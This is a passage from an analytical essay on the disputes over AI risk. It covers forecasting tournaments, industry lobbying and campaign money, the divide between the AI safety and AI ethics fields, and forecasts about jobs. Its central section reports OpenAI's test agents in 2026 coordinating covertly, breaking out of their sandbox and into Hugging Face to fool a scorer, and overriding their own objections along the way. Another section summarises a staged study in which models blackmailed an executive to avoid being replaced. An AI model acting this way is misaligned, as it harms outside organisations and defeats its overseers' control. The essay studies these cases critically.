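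Each group gave the most weight to the opinions of people like themselves. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means the same news may persuade one group and have little effect on the other.

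Sceptics also have a mathematical reason for being unable to name a likely event that would alarm them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will put it at 1% or more in 2030, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. If they thought alarming news was likelier than that, they should be more worried now. The same is true of anyone who is very confident, whether they are right or wrong, so it is unfair to call a sceptic closed-minded just for failing to name such an event.

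All these conditional forecasts are shaky. After ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two events, concerned participants said such events would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour on a version of the same question, they said the events would lower it to 17%. Perhaps some had realised that governments would react. The concerned participants also said new policies would not affect their estimates much, shortly before three of them lowered their estimates because of new interest in policy. With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of questions could be due to chance.

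Another possible test is to check whose earlier predictions came true. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard AI tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

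Taken alone, this favours the people who worry more about AI. But experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that by 2024 machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Assuming that technology moves fast helped in forecasting AI but not carbon removal, so the right reference class is not obvious.

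Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of the long-term risks. So neither sceptics nor pessimists can claim that better forecasters tend to share their view.

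Many of the remaining questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Even if one side's forecasts for 2030 prove clearly better, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much this should increase trust in that side's forecasts for 2100.

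## How the same event is read in opposite ways

People on opposite sides of the dispute cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They mostly agree on what OpenAI's agents did, but disagree about why it happened and what it means for more capable systems.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do.

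The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way, so many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined the exchange. But of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part in it.

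The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read about the test online, and believed an automated scorer would fail them for not getting the answer in the required way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names looking up solutions online as "a primary driver". The two accounts overlap. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 cited solutions or the records of earlier attempts.

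The check they feared did not exist. OpenAI's scorer looked only at the answer, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier.

The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. One overrode its own objection, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but it found none that tried.

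Much remains unknown. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine, and their questions needed its approval. They did not look into how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. However, it was one of the two models in the attack, and it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. Nobody has explained why many of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR also inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may not fully show what caused their behaviour.

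In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR notes that other companies' agents have set up unauthorised message boards too.

### An early form of loss of control

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and says its models are reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". Amodei's phrase about a "fanatically devoted collective" fits this reading too.

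The case for it rests on how well the break-in matches instrumental convergence. The agents were pursuing a harmless goal, a high test score, yet they tried to get into more and more computers because access is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered whatever might help the group.

The theory only predicts that a system will avoid shutdown when shutdown would get in the way of its goal. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Their attitude to shutdown looks like a poor match for the theory, but an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose from being shut down.

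A better objection is that people could stop the agents once they noticed them. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. METR also found that the agents often reasoned about getting around automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people. So the break-in was not loss of control in the strict sense. Those who see it as an early form of it can answer that OpenAI took six more days to notice, during which agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

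### An ordinary security failure

Others describe the break-in as an ordinary corporate mishap. The cybersecurity advisers at IANS titled their piece *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison called it an "accidental attack" in the title of his own piece, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

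The main evidence for this reading is that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. The managers who dealt with the crash had not understood the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

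OpenAI's later tests also support this reading. The company found that a model could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But both are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it had studied this attack at length.

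A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents share what they find. It would cut the 700 attackers to seven, but at Hugging Face a single agent found the first way in and hundreds of others followed.

### Distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, blames the way companies train their models. He argued this on X in September, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026), and then in an essay that Social Europe published as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. Companies reward models for crude measures of success, such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores, so the models learn to score well in ways nobody wanted, including cheating, flattery and confident wrong answers. He calls the result "distorted intelligence".

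A small calculation shows how this could happen with an impossible task. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing and nothing otherwise. If it honestly reports that the task cannot be done, it gets 0. If it tries to cheat and succeeds once in 50 attempts, it averages 0.02 points. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more, so it favours cheating even though cheating nearly always fails. If an honest report earned half a point, cheating would have to work more than half the time to earn more.

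OpenAI's findings fit this explanation quite well. In one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, the agents increasingly probed places they were not meant to look, and training reinforced the habit. Unauthorised communication also increased. The company is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

More speculatively, Acemoglu also suspects that as companies keep adjusting the same large model to teach it law, then coding, then mathematics, each new skill may distort the rest. He thinks the incident may have revealed something like a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, while most people, he says, see a supercar that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He expects "a brittle house of cards" that fails more often as people demand more of it. He would give models narrow jobs,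 such as legal work, each with its own simple measures of success.

The evidence for brittleness is mixed. The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, which does not suggest superior intelligence. But they also divided up the work, corrected some of their mistakes and got into a well-defended company. The investigators did not examine whether teaching the model one skill had damaged another, so this part of the theory remains a suspicion, as Acemoglu himself says.

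Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to Acemoglu on X and collected the debate in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* in October 2026 (Gans, 2026). He agrees that people in the laboratories choose what a model learns to aim for, and that their choices may not suit everyone else. But he rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, and writes that cases like this one are "super AND distorted intelligence". He points to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal to disaster. Hinton's carbon dioxide example makes the same point.

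Gans is right that a system can be highly capable and still have a faulty goal. The faulty goal is not evidence of how capable the system is, and greater capability makes the system more dangerous, just as a bigger engine makes a car without brakes more dangerous. Part of the disagreement also comes from definitions. Acemoglu describes intelligence as general-purpose, holistic and "well-adapted to its environment", so a system that pursues a bad measure brilliantly is less intelligent in his sense, while Gans would still call it brilliant.

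They disagree more seriously about the remedy. Gans thinks that confining AI to approved uses is "basically anti-experimentation" and would leave discovery to a few organisations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, because people have learned to live with each other's distortions. That approach works when the damage can be repaired, as it has been possible to do so far with the break-in, but it would not work for the kind of failure Yudkowsky expects. Acemoglu does not expect that failure either, so his case for confinement has to rest on smaller harms that are common enough to justify giving up some experiments.

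### A story that serves the companies

Sceptics already suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to advertise their products. In September 2026, Musk suggested that the warning in Coxon's posts was a coordinated operation, Infobae reports. He was not referring to Hugging Face.

The break-in itself can hardly have been a publicity stunt. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its agents to it. A company seeking attention could also have found ways that caused it less trouble. OpenAI then delayed training, and CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded more information and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

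It is more plausible that OpenAI shaped the story afterwards. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Hugging Face were addressing a "security incident". Five weeks later, it called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world" and stressed that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from METR's report, and it asked the investigators to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, accused OpenAI of "demanding these extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

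METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of computing from OpenAI to analyse the records. It says it stands by its conclusions, some of which are unflattering, such as the finding that agents broke into a company to get round a check that did not exist. What the companies stand to gain from such stories depends as much on their finances as on this case.

### Where the readings really conflict

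| Reading | What its supporters should expect next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | More capable models break out of better-guarded systems and start hiding it from people | Several more capable generations stay within bounds, even where they have good opportunities not to |
| Security failure | Incidents become rare at companies that isolate and monitor their agents | Agents break out while every safeguard is running and staff respond promptly |
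| Distorted intelligence | Models cheat wherever companies reward a crude score, and narrow systems cause less trouble | Models still break out after training that rewards honest stopping, or narrow systems misbehave as often |
| Publicity | Companies give dramatic accounts of danger but limit what outsiders can examine | A company gives investigators free access and publishes findings that damage it |

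The first three readings are largely compatible. Training can teach agents to cheat, missing safeguards can let them cheat outside the test, and more capable agents may be harder to contain. OpenAI accepts all three. Its technical report describes the break-in as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop. The publicity reading can also be partly true, because a company can make good use of an event that embarrassed it.

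The two sides disagree about whether better training and monitoring will be enough to keep models under control as they improve. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. Those who expect loss of control think a sufficiently capable model will get past any safeguards its developers put in place. The break-in doesn't settle the disagreement, because training had reinforced the cheating and the monitors were not running. Each side can therefore treat it as confirmation, so people who take the same alarming evidence equally seriously can end up further apart.

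A fuller investigation would help more than further argument about the same facts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove it. If they traced it to a few bad training tasks and it disappeared once the company replaced them, that would strongly support Acemoglu's explanation, whereas its return in a new form would strongly support the more pessimistic reading.

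A period without reported incidents would be harder to interpret. A model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour would look the same as one that behaved well until somebody caught it.

### Does a staged test count?

Before 2026, the best-known examples of AI systems defying their operators came from experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In one comparison, explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

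Critics object that researchers wrote a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research of this kind to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They ask for proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want".

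Anthropic's researchers had some evidence that the models weren't just role-playing. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. Staged tests might therefore understate the danger. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

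Part of the criticism doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in. This was also a test, and the agents knew it, but nobody had written a plot to tempt them, and the company they attacked was real. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server," so it had understood the limit. The break-in is much weaker evidence about everyday use, because the agents ran without the protections of a public product and were often given tasks that nobody could solve.

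Anthropic's experiment has the advantage that other researchers can repeat it and change one condition at a time. Nobody can do that with the break-in, because OpenAI has deactivated the model responsible for most of the attack. METR reports that even OpenAI's researchers cannot use it.

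## Interests, money and separate research communities

When Musk suggested that Coxon's warning was a coordinated operation, he answered an argument by asking what the speaker stood to gain, which is common in this dispute. Investors say companies warn of disaster to win rules that burden smaller rivals. Critics of the industry say investors and chip makers deny the danger because slowing down would cost them money. Researchers who study catastrophe and researchers who study present harms suspect each other of protecting their own fields. These interests all exist, but it is much harder to show that they explain anyone's beliefs.

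### Do companies advertise danger?

Anyone who warns that a product might end the world also tells investors that the product is powerful. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) claim that powerful companies promote AGI to raise their value. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a variant called safety-washing, in which company leaders warn of catastrophe, present themselves as the responsible people, and conclude that they must build the technology before somebody worse does. The timing of Amodei's call to slow down gives critics some support, since The Standard reported the same month that Anthropic was heading towards a historic public share sale.

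Fear is a poor advertisement to everyone except investors, though. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of American voters in an exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections said AI would do society more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

The companies also don't seem eager to publish bad news. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for those about its downsides. This is one anonymous account, and a company might still prefer talk of a distant superintelligence to talk of faults in the product it sells today. But the account is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use fear as marketing.

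Accelerationists add that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them, which economists call regulatory capture. A $5 million audit, for example, would take half the revenue of a startup with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Altman did ask for licences in 2023, and Anthropic supports the AI laws of New York and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

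Large AI companies have mostly lobbied against strict rules, which suggests that they don't expect to benefit from them. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to documents that Time magazine published the next year. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models test them and accept liability for some disasters. Anthropic softened its objections only after lawmakers amended the bill, and the governor vetoed it anyway. A later California law, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares startups.

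Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but companies do not have to report which side of an issue they took.

There is better evidence for a different complaint, that companies talk about danger in general but resist particular rules. Anthropic is a partial exception. Its support for strict laws could still be self-serving, because it already does some of the testing those laws require and less careful rivals would have to catch up.

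### Do investors and chip makers deny it?

The accusation against Huang and Andreessen is simpler, since both men dismiss the danger and both have a financial interest in AI. Huang's company, Nvidia, became the first worth $5 trillion in 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*), and a pause in training would reduce its chip sales. Andreessen's firm owns a large stake in OpenAI, and he has spent heavily to elect politicians who he hopes will keep regulation light.

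But someone who thinks AI is safe and valuable will naturally invest in it, so the belief may have led to the investment. In 2011, four years before OpenAI was founded, Andreessen was already celebrating what software would do to the economy.

People also use this kind of explanation inconsistently. Amodei and Huang both get richer if AI companies do well. That shared interest can't explain both why Amodei warns of disaster and why Huang calls such warnings nonsense, unless somebody can say why it pushes them in opposite directions. Huang's opposition to pauses is fairly easy to explain, since he would lose sales. Amodei's warnings are harder to explain this way, because a pause would slow his company too.

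### Campaign money on both sides

Donations in the midterm elections are better evidence of what people in the industry want than their speeches are, because donors had to decide what to pay for. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. The table takes the amounts raised from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results from NDTV Profit.

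| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules and more government oversight |
| Main donors | Andreessen's firm and its founders; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

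The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

So the industry's money doesn't reflect a single position. Even Brockman's position is unclear. He gave Leading the Future $25 million, then backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. In November he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer one set of federal rules. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*.

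The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports that the advertisements usually left out AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network ran one saying a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network similarly used a quotation from Trump to praise a Utah Republican and commended an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

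Leading the Future's 85% success rate is unimpressive because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Spending on candidates also did not guarantee their loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules.

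Both networks also conceal some of their funding. The Los Angeles Times reports that Public First has taken millions from anonymous donors. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules.

### Researchers with a field to defend

Researchers compete for grants and attention, which gives them a reason to think their own subject is the urgent one. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe AI safety and AI ethics as struggling over these resources.

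The accusation of financial self-interest is easiest to make against the AI safety field, which has more money than it used to. Most of that money comes from donors close to effective altruism. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer. Many of the people it pays would lose their jobs if everyone concluded that the danger was imaginary.

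This explanation doesn't fit the founders of the field, though. Until quite recently, most academics thought alignment was "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger puts it, and there was little money in it, so people who joined then can hardly have done so for their careers. The explanation is more plausible for some recent arrivals, since applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Transformer's criticism of this community deserves a little extra weight because its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

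AI ethics researchers also have a stake in the dispute, because talk of superintelligence makes their work on biased software look minor. But Gebru lost a senior job at Google over a paper on present harms, and the institute she founded opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, a small sum by comparison. LeCun now runs a startup that builds his preferred alternative to language models, though he was recommending that alternative years before he founded the company.

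Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether anyone who writes about existential risk has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to it. This is a fair question, and it also applies to their review. They declare no competing interests, but they want more attention paid to how AI is embedded in society, which is what their field studies.

### When a motive should lower trust

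*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), a commentary in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, proposes a camp for people who believe both that the heads of AI companies may be fooling the public and that AI may kill everyone. These beliefs are compatible, because someone with a motive to warn of a danger may still be right about it.

A motive affects how much a person's word should count. Suppose a company head who believes AI is dangerous says so in public 60% of the time, and one who doesn't believe it says so 20% of the time. A warning then triples the odds that the speaker believes it. But if warnings help to raise money, the one who doesn't believe it may also give them 60% of the time, and then listeners can't learn what the speaker thinks from a warning. That isn't evidence that AI is safe, so they should leave their estimate of the danger unchanged, but people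 who catch an executive exaggerating often lower it.

A warning is more credible when it could cost the speaker money, because few people would take that risk for a belief they did not hold. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI let him keep them.

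This is strong evidence that both men believe what they say, but people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. How much their warnings add to the evidence on AI risk depends on what they saw at work. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, so much of his warning rests on forecasts that outsiders can make too. Thousands of their colleagues stayed, for reasons that may include money and disagreement with the warnings. Sceptics can almost never make the same sacrifice, because nobody has to resign from an AI company to say that AI is ordinary software.

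Motives matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word. Anyone can examine Russell's argument about the coffee robot, whoever pays his salary. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attackers more than a day early, so the company's interest is a good reason to doubt it.

### How the two fields grew apart

AI safety grew out of the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned many of their worries into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the job. AI ethics came from social theory, applied ethics and the study of how science and society affect each other, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

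The two fields describe the same failure differently. Suppose a hiring program rejects most women. A safety researcher might say that its developers gave it the wrong objective, and look for a better one. An ethics researcher would ask why the company's past hiring was biased, who decided to automate it, and how rejected applicants can appeal. Both might call the program badly "aligned", but the safety researcher would mean that people have failed to control it, and the ethics researcher that it is unjust.

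Even the meaning of "AI safety" is in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the simple view that the term covers all research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include Gebru's work. They note that people in the field often define it more narrowly, as research on catastrophic risks from future systems.

The two groups also collect different kinds of evidence. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a classic of AI ethics, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The study measured errors in existing programs. Nobody can audit a system that does not exist yet, so safety researchers rely more on theory, forecasts and staged tests, which can describe a future failure without showing that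 it will happen.

Ahmed and colleagues call such a shared way of producing knowledge an epistemic culture. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the one in AI safety takes shape through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Its introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career with the community's help, builds language models at a company and reads the community's papers in the evenings. The paper also discusses the FTX Future Fund, which gave the movement a large amount of money in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

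Ahmed and colleagues show how someone in AI safety could spend years hearing the same few ideas from friends, employers and funders. But economists and doctors also train newcomers in shared assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out AI ethics and other communities, so their paper can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities.

Transformer's reporting suggests that the AI safety community is unusually closed in at least one respect, which is its distance from ordinary peer review. Much of its research appears first on preprint servers or on the forum LessWrong. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, one reason he heard was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, gives a better reason. He says that even the fastest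 conferences take about three months, and the models change too quickly for that. Preprints are normal throughout machine learning, and open forums do attract criticism, though mostly from people who already read them.

AI ethics has had two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no equivalent for AI safety when they compared research in the two fields. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two conferences, but had to assemble 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of laboratories and individuals. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

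AI safety and AI ethics researchers share worries but don't collaborate much. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and sorted them by keywords. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If researchers had chosen partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

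The method probably exaggerates the gap between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the papers they write, so co-authors tend to look alike because a shared paper counts towards each author's label. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

### Eugenics and the argument from origins

Gebru and Torres give the harshest account of where AI safety comes from. They trace the drive to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL and which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind this drive descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their account, racist and ableist attitudes survive in these movements, and companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they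 do.

Some of the historical links are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s.

Eli Sennesh and the transhumanist James Hughes replied in a 2023 essay that the acronym lumps together people with opposed politics, including left-wing futurists, and makes loose connections look like something close to a conspiracy. The dispute over AI risk partly supports their reply, since Andreessen and Yudkowsky both come from the circles that Gebru and Torres describe but want nearly opposite laws.

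A claim's origins are also poor evidence of whether it is true. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed much of modern statistics, including the standard measure of correlation, which researchers on bias use every day. Likewise, a movement's origins have no bearing on whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about values. If a movement inherited the idea that some people are worth more than others, this could affect what it counts as a good future and whose suffering it is willing to leave for later.

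### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues examined how well the academic literature supports its claims about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly journals and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed defined AGI vaguely or treated machines as rivals with humanlike minds. One assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Others made numerical forecasts, which the reviewers thought made guesses look precise. Hardly any discussed the chips, investment and ownership that AI depends on. The reviewers conclude that existential risks are closer to speculative "wishful-worries" than to dangers that politicians should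 treat as a priority.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which favour dramatic papers. The databases leave out the preprints and forum posts where safety researchers do much of their work, and the reviewers concede that critics also seem to publish elsewhere. The weakest papers rely on machine consciousness, which Russell's and Hinton's arguments do not. The reviewers also say Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but he is one of its best-known opponents. A review of 81 academic papers can't show why companies talk about AGI, so the claim that they do it to raise their value needs other evidence.

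The complaint about chips and money is the most useful one, because a forecast of superintelligence is incomplete without an account of who will pay for the computing power. But this gap may be in the journals more than in the field as a whole. In June 2024, three months before the search, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays that includes a chapter on chips, electricity and investment. He published it on his own website, so a search of journal databases would not have found it.

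## Why arguments about jobs and superintelligence miss each other

AI companies expect employers to pay for much of that computing power, partly with money that now goes on wages. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, Anthropic implied that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and derived the figure largely from the incomes of the world's knowledge workers. A company that hopes to earn much of that sum presumably expects to replace many workers.

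American unemployment was about 4.1% in the autumn of 2026. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, puts that only half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out. This is fairly good evidence against some forecasts about jobs, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of a superintelligence, or on who should pay for the damage AI does now.

### Half of entry-level jobs, or half a percentage point

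In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Three months later, Goldman Sachs estimated in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that unemployment would probably rise by about half a percentage point while displaced workers looked for new jobs. Unemployment was already a little above 4%, so the rise Amodei described was 6 to 16 points, or 12 to 32 times Goldman's estimate. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, American unemployment has stayed above 10% for a long period only once, in the Great Depression.

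The two forecasts assume different things about almost every step between a clever program and a lost job.

| | Amodei | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Matches or beats people at more and more office work, and keeps improving | Could automate tasks that fill about 25% of American working hours |
| How fast employers adopt it | Possibly within a couple of years, with many firms switching at once | Over about ten years |
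| What displaced workers do next | Many may find it hard to contribute to the economy at all | Find other work, some of it in new occupations |

The economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong based Goldman's estimate on the effects of earlier technology. Each extra percentage point of productivity growth from labour-saving technology has typically raised American unemployment by 0.3 points, and the effect has vanished after two years. They expect AI to raise productivity by about 15%. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by 0.45 points (1.5 × 0.3), close to their estimate of half a point. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI will affect workers the way earlier machines did.

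Briggs and Dong acknowledge that unemployment could stay high if AI made human input redundant in many kinds of production. They consider this unlikely, partly because about 60% of Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse*, from the American think tank AEI, quotes Goldman as doubting that unemployment would stay higher for good, as long as people keep an edge over machines in some parts of production. People who expect superintelligence think that condition will not hold.

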